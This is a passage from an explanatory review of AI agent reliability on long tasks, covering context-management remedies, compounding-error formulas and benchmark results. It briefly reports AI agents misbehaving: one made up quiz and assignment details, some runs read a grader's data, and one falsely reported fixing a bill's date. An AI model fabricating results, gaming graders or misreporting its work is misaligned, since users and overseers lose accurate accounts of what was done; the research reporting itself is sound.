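- **Clearing** removes old tool results, or replaces them with a short placeholder (masking). With masking, the text of a taxi receipt would disappear, but the agent's own step of entering 18.40 would stay.
- **Summarising** is the usual form of compaction, in which a model writes the shorter version.
- **Notes** go into files outside the context, which the agent can open again later.
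- **Calling tools from code** means that the agent writes a program that uses the tools, and only the program's final output enters the context.
- **Folding** treats a subtask as a separate branch. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Context-Folding, in which the agent collapses the branch into a concise summary once the subtask is done.

Zeng and colleagues tried most of these on LOCA-bench with environments of 128,000 tokens. They also tried telling the agent after every tool call how much context space it had left.

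| Remedy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clear old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clear old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Summarise | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Show remaining space | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Keep notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Call tools from code | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so clearing old tool results gained each model one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The test was also a weak one for clearing and summarising, because many Gemini and GPT-5.2 runs probably never got long enough to trigger either. For those two models, the harness started to clear or summarise only at 200,000 tokens, and their runs without any remedy averaged 101,000 and 141,000.

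Calling tools from code is the only remedy that clearly helped all three models. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's success from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the method. More elaborate help can reduce success, though. The same model scored 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent harness, which has built-in summarising and can pass work to sub-agents. On the course-page tasks, it launched many sub-agents without the tools they needed, had to do the work itself, and eventually made up some of the quiz and assignment details.

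Code helps with the failures described earlier. A program can request every page of products, so the agent doesn't mistake the first 100 for the whole shop, and the product descriptions never enter the context. It can also pass a reading from the database to the report as a variable, so the model can't retype 1.61 as 2.46. Lin and colleagues got an even clearer result with Qwen3.8-Max.

| What the harness did | 128,000 | 256,000 |
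|---|---:|---:|
| Summarised old history | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Removed old history, with a tool to recall it | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Let the agent call tools from code | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll: code plus a searchable archive | 89.3% | 86.7% |

At the larger size, Scroll, the paper's own system, solved just one more task than the agent that called tools from code without it, so nearly all of the improvement came from calling tools from code. The method depends on the model programming well. With Scroll and the same instructions, Kimi-K2.7 succeeded on only 32.0% of the tasks at the larger size, and weaker models made more programming errors or stopped too early.

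### Masking compared with summarising

Summarising requires an extra call to a model, while masking requires almost no extra computation. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summarising is worth the extra call on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of the coding agent. The masking method hid all tool output more than ten steps old and kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The summarising method condensed 21 steps at a time and also left the latest ten untouched. The table shows success rates and the average cost per repair for three of the five setups.

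| Model | Full record | Masking | Summarising |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods usually cost about half as much as keeping the full record, and the difference between them was small. Summarising didn't consistently repair more software than masking. Either method can do harm, since both reduced success by a statistically significant amount in the last row.

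Masking may work well in software repair because an agent that needs a hidden file can open it again. Other information is harder to recover. A search may return different results the next day, and repeating a payment to see its confirmation number could result in paying twice.

### What disappears when the record is cut

*MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) reports that its agent, which runs materials simulations over several days, declines in stages as it loses early messages. It first forgets exact file paths and settings. As more messages disappear, it loses count of its rounds and forgets when it was supposed to stop, so it repeats or contradicts earlier decisions. After messages have been cut several times, it may forget the whole plan and try to start again from the beginning. The developers observed this in their own work and give no rates.

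MatClaw now trims older messages more heavily. It leaves the newest messages alone, keeps only the beginning and end of the tool results before them, replaces still older results with placeholders, and removes the oldest messages. It never removes the original task description, so the instruction not to send anything in the expense-report example would be kept. The full record stays on disk with a short summary of each step, so the agent can find and reread anything that was cut.

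Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, give a mathematical reason for keeping the originals. Suppose a record contains N unrelated items of k bits each, but the context has room for only B bits. After the cut, someone picks an item at random and the agent must reproduce it exactly. If all it has is the shortened record, then

chance of success ≤ B / (N × k) + 1 / k

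With 100 items of 1,000 bits and room for 10,000 bits, an agent can succeed at most 10.1% of the time, however well it compresses the record. An agent that can look the item up in an archive can always succeed. Real records are easier to summarize, because an agent can often tell that the amounts on a receipt will matter and the hotel's advertising won't. But whoever writes the summary has to predict which details the agent will need, and will sometimes be wrong.

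Experiments consistently show that condensing an agent's record harms its recall of exact details most. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-Max on questions about conversations of 10 million tokens. When summaries replaced the original conversations, its score fell from 73.1 to 19.9, and to almost zero on questions that needed exact values. *Context Language Models* (2026) reports that summaries sometimes lost or invented information when GPT-5.4 had to work within 32,000 tokens. In *MemoryArena* (2026), where later sessions build on earlier ones, agents that retrieved passages from earlier sessions did better than agents with heavily condensed memories when they needed particulars such as the time slots in a group's travel plan. In the Pokémon game, where every clue matters, the memory systems that Fang and colleagues added to a Qwen3 model mostly made it perform worse.

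Summaries can still help. When asked for an overview of a long conversation, a system that had prepared condensed notes in advance scored 91.9, compared with 70.5 for Scroll, though the two used different models.

#### Archives that the agent can reopen

Xu and colleagues compared several remedies on LOCA-bench, using Gemini 3 Flash with environments of 128,000 tokens and a context limit of the same size. The plain agent solved 22.7% of the tasks. Clearing old results raised this to 26.7%, masking to 28.0%, summarising to 29.3% and Context-Folding to 34.7%. A harness that automatically moved old material into an archive, where the agent could read it again, reached 44.0%. Their own system, VISTA, which lets the agent choose what to archive and shows it the size and age of every block in its context, reached 50.7%.

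That display seems to matter more than the archive. VISTA solved 38 of the 75 tasks, 34 when the agent couldn't reopen archived material, and 28 when it could reopen material but couldn't see the sizes. Models are bad at judging size for themselves. When four of them estimated the total size of their context, they were typically off by 43–84%. Without the display, the agent also archived far more and looked back less. Across all tasks, it archived material 255 times and retrieved it 57 times without the display, compared with 69 and 105 times with it.

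Absolute scores depend heavily on the setup, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons across studies. Gemini 3 Flash solved at least 84% of the tasks in the smallest surroundings in this study, with or without VISTA, but only 64.0% in the study by Zeng and colleagues.

Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Folio*, made the record grow further by giving the agent 15 LOCA-bench tasks one after another in a single session. Their system, Folio, writes a short index entry for each tool call as it works. When the record gets too long, the harness keeps the index and removes most of the old results, which the agent can still look up. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Folio solved 66 of 75 tasks, compared with 54 when the same harness used summaries written by the model instead. Shortening the record typically took 0.6 seconds instead of 101, and the whole test cost less than half as much.

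The archive may not account for all of the improvement. Folio typically shortened the record at about 242,000 tokens, while the other version did so at about 908,000, so the other version's agent spent much of its time working with a very long context. Folio's lead over Claude Code (59 tasks solved) and Codex (57) could be due to chance. An automatic scan also flagged between 8 and 27 runs per system for reading the grader's data, and the totals include those runs.

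### When the model decides what to cut

Harnesses usually cut the record when the context fills to a fixed level, which may happen in the middle of a calculation. The model might choose a better moment. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models a tool for replacing any part of their history with a summary, and archived the originals. The main test had 90 questions about US government finances that required searching through long documents. The researchers limited the context to between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens, using the small limits to simulate much longer jobs.

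With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of the questions correctly when it managed its own record and 21% when the harness summarised automatically. The advantage shrank as the limit rose. Claude Opus 5.5 used the tool in only 4% of tasks, and at the small limits it did worse than with automatic summaries. When warned that space was running out, it mostly answered straight away instead of making room to continue, which resembles the behaviour of the agent that stopped after 100 products.

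Some models also cut too early. Most waited until the context was 85% full when instructed to. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first cut at 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. This did no measurable harm to Claude or GPT-6.1 Sol. But at limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries, even though they had plenty of space left. Devoto and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, since Kimi K3's developers penalised it for overly long runs, which may have taught it to discard tokens it had room to keep.

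## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose an agent preparing an expense report reads 99% of receipts correctly. If the report has 40 receipts, the total is right only if all 40 readings are right. The chance of that is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about one report in three would have a wrong total.

The same calculation works for any number of steps. If per-step reliability is p and the task has n steps, then

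chance of success = p^n

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out what this assumes. The agent is equally reliable at every step, whatever happened before, and it never corrects a mistake, so a single error fails the task. Under those assumptions, the number of steps H that the agent can complete at a success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step reliability | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
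|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors out of ten and makes the achievable task ten times as long. When the error rate is low, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by that rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks can therefore give an illusion of slowing progress. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on such a test gains only one point, but it can now handle tasks twice as long.

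The table also shows that an agent can handle far fewer steps when the user requires a higher success rate. An agent with 99% per-step reliability has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task, but if the user requires a 99% chance of success, the task can have only one step.

To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, an agent must make fewer than one error per 1.4 million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built for tasks of that length. Because full runs are expensive, its developers estimated the per-step success rate from a random sample of steps. This estimate is useful only if the error rate doesn't rise with the size of the task, and on their puzzle the rate stayed stable as they added disks. The formula suits this puzzle better than it suits most jobs, because the puzzle's steps are much more alike.

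### A measured error rate from three clinics

In *GraphFlow*, Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) apply the formula to an error rate from real use. During 2025, their company's workflow software placed orders in the electronic health records of three clinics. Each of its 8,728 runs included one call to create an order, and 97.08% of those calls succeeded. At that rate, all the calls would succeed in 86% of workflows with five such calls and 74% of those with ten. These last two figures are calculated rather than measured, because each run had only one call to create an order.

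The failures mostly happened because a clinician lacked permission to place orders in a department or because someone had duplicated or deleted a patient's record, and they had little to do with language models. Failures like these are unlikely to be independent. If a clinician places ten orders, the last nine will probably succeed or fail with the first, because they all depend on the same permission.

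The clinics also differed a lot, with success rates of 88.9%, 99.0% and 100%. Applying the formula to each clinic separately and weighting the results by number of runs gives 79% for ten calls instead of 74%. The formula underestimates success when it uses one average rate for cases that differ.

### Ord's half-life

It is often unclear what counts as a step. Writing a function could be one step or fifty. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, avoided the problem by measuring a task by how long it takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T50 is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

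chance of success = 0.5^(t / T50)

If an agent has the same chance p of getting through each minute of a task without failing, its chance of completing an n-minute task is p^n. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. T50, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Ord uses this to explain why being able to do one day's work doesn't mean an agent can do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

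Ord used data from METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. METR had fitted its results with an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. Ord drew his own curve, which has one parameter, over METR's graphs for six agents and judged by eye that it fitted about as well overall as METR's. He preferred his curve because it was simpler, but he ran no formal test and said one was needed.

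If the failure rate is constant, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length it completes 50% of the time. Ord also checked this prediction against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, which were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were.

Human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The humans in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes, although mixing people of different ability in one graph could produce the same curve.

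In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a model in which the failure rate can change with the length of the task:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

If k is 1, this model is the same as the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The two models' predictions differ little near T50 and a lot elsewhere.

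| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One hundredth of T50 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth of T50 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times T50 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents are therefore better on very long tasks than the half-life model implied, and worse on short ones. For an agent with a T50 of ten hours, the half-life model predicts 99% success on tasks of about nine minutes, while a k of 0.6 predicts it on tasks of about half a minute. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than this second model and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that the task lengths for 99% success are very uncertain, which matters because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

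The failure rate can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. The curves compare short tasks with long ones and don't record when each run failed. As Ord noted in his first paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can bend the curve in the same way. Suppose per-step reliability stays at 99% on half the tasks and 90% on the other half. The average success rate is then 63% at ten steps and 47% at 20, whereas a constant failure rate would give 39% at 20 steps (63% squared). The average falls more slowly after the tenth step because most of the hard tasks have already failed by then, and those still running are mainly easy ones.

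### The same subtasks, alone and in a chain

Testing whether errors multiply requires success rates for the same steps done separately and in sequence, and *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its agents use simulated online services through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. Each task starts with a request that has failed, for example because an access token has expired, and the agent must fix the problem and return a piece of data. A program generated 13 services, most of them with 20 subtasks, which agents attempted one at a time and in chains of increasing length. Nineteen models tried each of the 467 tasks five times.

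Wan and colleagues predicted the success rate for each chain by multiplying the success rates of its subtasks, separately for every model and service. For chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the predicted rate was 41.4%, but the actual rate was 74.4%.

Those figures leave out two services whose 20-subtask chains no model passed. Including them lowers the observed rate to 60.9%. The grader for these chains checks intermediate steps that the request doesn't mention, so the models may have failed because the request was underspecified rather than because the chains were long. Wan and colleagues leave the cause open.

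Making the predictions separately was important. Across all the services, agents passed 92.9% of single subtasks, and 0.929^20 is only 23%. Much of the difference between 23% and 41.4% is probably because some models perform better than others and some services are easier, as with the clinics. That doesn't explain the remaining 33 points.

One possibility is that many errors don't matter. A chain's grade depends on its last subtask and the earlier ones that later work needs, so an agent can skip or fail the rest and still pass. In successful runs on the 20-subtask chains, the median agent made 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. A predicted success rate of 41.4% for 20 subtasks corresponds to 95.7% for each, and at that rate an agent would pass 74.4% of chains of about seven subtasks. By this rough calculation, the whole gap would disappear if only a third of the subtasks counted, even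 with independent errors.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about the text that models write. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token passage would be correct only 37% of the time. The paper argues that a small share of key tokens carry most of the risk, and that the rest are nearly certain given the context. The chance that a passage is correct then falls much more slowly with length, because it depends mainly on the number of key tokens.

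Failures in APIFlow-Bench were also concentrated in two services. Agents failed 219 of 855 runs on the nine remaining 20-subtask chains, and 169 of those failures were in these two services, where agents passed 4.2% and 17.9% of the time. In the other seven services they passed about 92% of the time, almost the same as on single subtasks, so the overall average of 74.4% describes neither group well. In the two hard services, agents nearly always brought the service to the correct final state but then gave an answer with a wrong or missing value. This looks more like one difficult step at the end than small errors adding up over 20 subtasks.

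Wan and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap but tested neither. One is the selective grading, and the other is that agents that handle a service's early subtasks tend to handle its later ones too. Grading every intermediate subtask would show how much of the gap comes from ungraded steps.

#### When agents can repair mistakes

Recovery from errors could also help, though Wan and colleagues don't estimate its effect. Retrying a failed call after reading the error message helps agents in both settings, so such retries can't explain why chains succeed more often than predicted. Recovery could explain the gap only if agents later repaired mistakes left over from earlier subtasks.

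*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show how much such repairs could help. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of becoming unrecoverable. If the agent never corrects errors, only about 10% of runs are still sound or recoverable after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, the figure is about 60%. The probabilities are made up for illustration, but the model shows that an agent can do much better on long tasks by correcting its errors, even if it makes just as many.

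Real agents often miss chances to correct an error. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because all of these runs failed, they don't measure how often agents repair a mistake.

#### Passing once in five, or all five times

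In repeated runs of the same APIFlow-Bench tasks, models differed much more in consistency than in what they could do at their best. Across the 19 models, the share of tasks passed at least once in five runs ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while the share passed all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 7 points in the second measure, so most of that 44-point range reflects real differences between the models.

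GPT-5.4-mini, the least consistent model, passed 68.5% of its runs on average. If it had that success rate on every task, it would pass all five runs on 15% of tasks. It did so on 42.2%, so its failures are also concentrated in certain tasks.

Retrying until a run passes would close most of the gap between models, but not if each attempt has lasting effects, such as issuing a refund. The test uses models from July 2026 and earlier. Postman, where Wan and colleagues work, has since expanded its *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* to 24 models.

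### Results below the formula

Some models do worse on long tasks than p^n predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks, grouped by how long they take a person. It treated medium tasks as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks as four times as long as short ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% for long ones, but it passed only 22.2%. Mistral Nemo passed 12.1% of medium tasks, compared with a predicted 28.6%.

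The scores reported by Khanal and colleagues don't support a general rule that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, although they conclude that it does. Repeating the calculation for all ten models shows that six scored below the prediction on medium tasks and only two did on long ones. DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest models, passed 84.8% of long tasks, while the formula predicts 74.5%. The task lengths assumed in the calculation are also rough, since short tasks take a person up to 5 minutes and long ones take 30 to 120 minutes.

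They attribute the shortfall to agents persisting in their mistakes, but that can't be the whole explanation, because p^n already counts any run with a mistake as a failure. Success rates can fall below p^n only if agents become more likely to make a first mistake as the run goes on, or if longer tasks contain harder steps. Sinha and colleagues did find that per-step accuracy declined during a run.

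*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful baseline but not an established law. It predicts that runs will go either well or catastrophically wrong, but says there is no reliable way yet to tell which in advance. This fits the split between services in APIFlow-Bench, where most chains nearly always passed and two nearly always failed.

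### Passing most checkpoints and failing the task

In longer and more realistic work, agents often complete much of a task and still fail. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in a browser, using 23 real applications for jobs such as accounting, healthcare administration and project management. Most of the 106 tasks took more than 100 actions. Each task had a set of checkpoints, such as whether an invoice exists and has the right amount. The checkpoint score gives partial credit for each one passed, while full completion requires passing all of them.

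| Model | Checkpoint score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 3.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.1% | 0.9% |

The best model completed four of the 106 tasks, so the differences in the last column amount to one to three tasks. All of these models now have stronger successors.

Shi and colleagues use p^n to explain the gap between the two scores. An agent that passes each of 12 checkpoints 95% of the time passes all 12 only 54% of the time. This helps explain why full completion is much rarer than partial success, but the formula again exaggerates the effect. With a 44% chance at each of ten checkpoints, an agent would pass them all about once in 3,700 attempts. Agents do better than that because checkpoints within a task tend to pass or fail together, and because the few tasks they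 completed were probably easier than average.

The tasks in the study by Khanal and colleagues have only three to six parts, and the scores for partial credit and full completion are close. On the longest tasks, Qwen3 32B earned 60% of the possible partial credit and fully completed 52% of the tasks. If it had passed each of four parts independently 60% of the time, it would have fully completed 13%. OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, has 108 long computer tasks with about 27 checkpoints each. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* reports that full-completion scores are low even for frontier models. An agent would need about 97.5% reliability at each of 27 independent checkpoints to have even odds of passing them all.

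One SaaS-Bench task shows how checkpoints can fail together. Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a client company, Arcturus Digital, in an accounting program and record its invoices and payments. It also filled in the contact person's name, and the program created an individual customer called Elena Vasquez. The agent attached all the later records to her. It then saw "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" in a report with the expected balance and took this as confirmation. The customer checkpoint was worth only 1 of 33 points, but the checks on invoices, payment and balance looked for the company by name, so the agent lost 10 points from this mistake. It lost another 15 elsewhere in the task.

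Small slips like this are not the main reason for low scores, though. When Shi and colleagues sorted the failed checks, the largest category was missing records, often because the agent never reached that part of the job. Every model also passed late checkpoints in a task less often than early ones.

#### An error noticed but not confirmed as fixed

In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to process an expense claim by approving it in a personnel system, entering a bill and a payment in the accounting program, and logging the finished job in a third application. It earned 16 of 20 points. The amounts were correct, but the bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March.

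At step 124 of 210, the agent noticed that the bill's date was wrong, wrote that it needed to change it and opened the bill for editing. By step 165, it had recorded the payment and marked the bill as finished without checking that the new date had been saved. At the end, it reported that the bill was dated 20 March, but the database still had 19 March.

The wrong date alone was enough to fail the task. The agent also failed a second check, which Shi and colleagues don't count as a real mistake, so it might not have received full credit even with the right date. Results on this task also varied widely between runs. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10% in three attempts from the same starting point.

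Reopening the bill would have taken the agent a step or two. A user could have corrected the date in seconds, but the final report gave them no reason to check it. Partial credit overstates the value of work like this, because the user has to check everything to find the error.

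## What makes steps less reliable as a run goes on

The formula p^n assumes that an agent is as reliable at its hundredth step as at its first. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead describes a chance of error that rises with the number of steps d:

chance of an error at step d = ε₀ + γ × d / L

Here ε₀ is the chance of an error at the start, γ sets how fast the model's attention to its own earlier results weakens, and L is the number of steps over which it can still use those results well. Even a small rise in the error rate at each step makes a long run much less likely to succeed. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.01 percentage points per step, it reaches only 1.1% at step 100, but the chance of completing all 100 steps without an error is 54%, compared with 90% if the rate had stayed at 0.1%. The paper estimates the formula's parameters from the overall decline in accuracy,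 so the formula describes the decline but doesn't identify its cause.

As a run goes on, the context gets longer, the agent completes more steps, and more of its own mistakes build up in its record. These normally increase together, so to measure the effect of one, an experiment has to change it and hold the other two fixed. The experiment also has to separate new errors from those caused by earlier ones, such as wrong totals calculated from a misread taxi fare.

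### A running sum with a rewritten history

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. An answer counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong.

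Nearly all the models did the first step perfectly, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the whole history was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as they made more of the history wrong, even though its length stayed the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

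Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, they may continue a pattern of wrong sums, just as they pick up a format from a few examples in a prompt. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

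The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct results instead of likely continuations. Another is that the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned from scratch each time.

Sinha and colleagues also put all the words in a single message and looked for the longest list a model could add up at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. This test has no earlier turns, so it shows how far reasoning extends a calculation but not whether it keeps a model's past mistakes from leading to new ones.

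### Failed actions in an agent's record

Because a running sum is far simpler than most work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that self-conditioning resembled 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general research questions. This is weak evidence, because an agent may repeat a mistake only because it never understood the task.

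Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in ALFWorld. They paused runs partway through, inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history, and let the agent continue, without changing the game state or the number of actions left. As a control, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

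| Turns inserted | Failed actions, a quarter of the way through | Neutral turns, a quarter of the way through | Failed actions, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions did more harm than neutral text in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. With three inserted turns, though, neutral text caused about two thirds as much loss as failed actions. Self-conditioning therefore seems real but modest in this setting, and much smaller than a simple comparison of runs would suggest. In ordinary runs, the same model succeeded 40.1% of the time when it made no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of the record. Most of that gap is probably because hard tasks cause both failed actions and failed runs.

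*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models also tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail, and that the tendency grows sharply after a second or third failure. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, but including the failed call in it, as many programming tools do by default, made the model about twice as likely to repeat the call. A harness can avoid this increase by leaving the call out.

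### Does the number of steps matter by itself?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the number of steps from the length of the context. Nine models worked on tasks of 2 to 32 steps, such as updating account balances or applying edits to a short string, under three conditions:

- **Full history:** the model receives one instruction per turn and sees the whole conversation.
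- **Shortened history:** the model receives the same instructions over the same number of turns, but sees only recent turns and a carried-over state.
- **Single prompt:** the model receives all the instructions at once.

Success fell faster as steps were added when the history was shortened, though shortening it should have helped if a long context were the problem. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with the shortened one. At those rates, a model that succeeds on 80% of two-step tasks would succeed on 41% of 32-step tasks with the full history and 20% with the shortened one. Scores with the single prompt were lower overall but declined at a similar rate to those with the full history. Mittal concludes that the decline comes from the number of steps, not the length of the context.

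The experiment doesn't establish that, because shortening the history also removed results the model needed, which could easily outweigh any benefit of a shorter text. The single prompt grows with every added instruction, so length and step count still rise together. More fundamentally, a model has no memory of its earlier steps apart from what is in its context, so the number of steps can affect it only through what those steps leave there, or because later steps are harder.

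Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as agents becoming more error-prone. But the models rarely recovered after a first error. If later answers were wrong only because an earlier balance was wrong, average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a new error stayed constant. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the change at each turn.

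The paper's projections for longer tasks are unreliable too. Mittal says they follow from an average per-step reliability of 0.61, and projects success rates of 42% for eight steps and 24% for 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. Reaching 42% over eight steps would require a per-step reliability of about 90%, and 24% over 100 steps would require 98.6%. Averaging separate projections for strong and weak models could produce such a pattern, but the paper describes a different method. The models, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are also old or small.

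#### The same kind of step, early and late

A better test compares the same kind of step early and late in a run. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 short records without reasoning. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, keep a running count and report whether the record's code had appeared before.

The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in the sums showed no clear rise. Errors in recognising repeated codes became about six times as frequent after step 200, but many of these involved codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could occur only late in the run. When the earlier copy was 5 or 40 records back, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The model also wrongly reported a new code as a repeat once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second half, perhaps because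 there were more similar codes to confuse it with.

Adding steps therefore did little by itself to reduce accuracy in this task. Late steps were less reliable mainly when they depended on distant information or on telling apart many similar items. But when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the count was wrong in all 20 runs, though the sums were about as accurate as before.

#### An exact chain of 196 tool calls

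In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a much longer chain of dependent steps. Their agent used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to calculate MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the agent had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next. A single wrong digit would make the result wrong.

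On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs never produced one, although some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped. Even if all 71 count as failures, the 20% success rate corresponds to a reliability of 99.2% per call, so a sharp drop in success after a few steps is not inevitable for language models. By comparison, GPT-4o-mini in Mittal's study always succeeded at following a chain of four links with a tool, but succeeded only 7% of the time with 16 links.

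The result depended heavily on the software around the model. With another provider, the same model never produced a correct code. It also failed when the harness removed its reasoning from earlier steps, and moving that reasoning into its visible messages didn't help. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that Qwen3 models benefited from losing their old reasoning. The models may have learned to work with different formats, so neither keeping nor removing old reasoning is a safe general rule.

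### Skipped and shifted items

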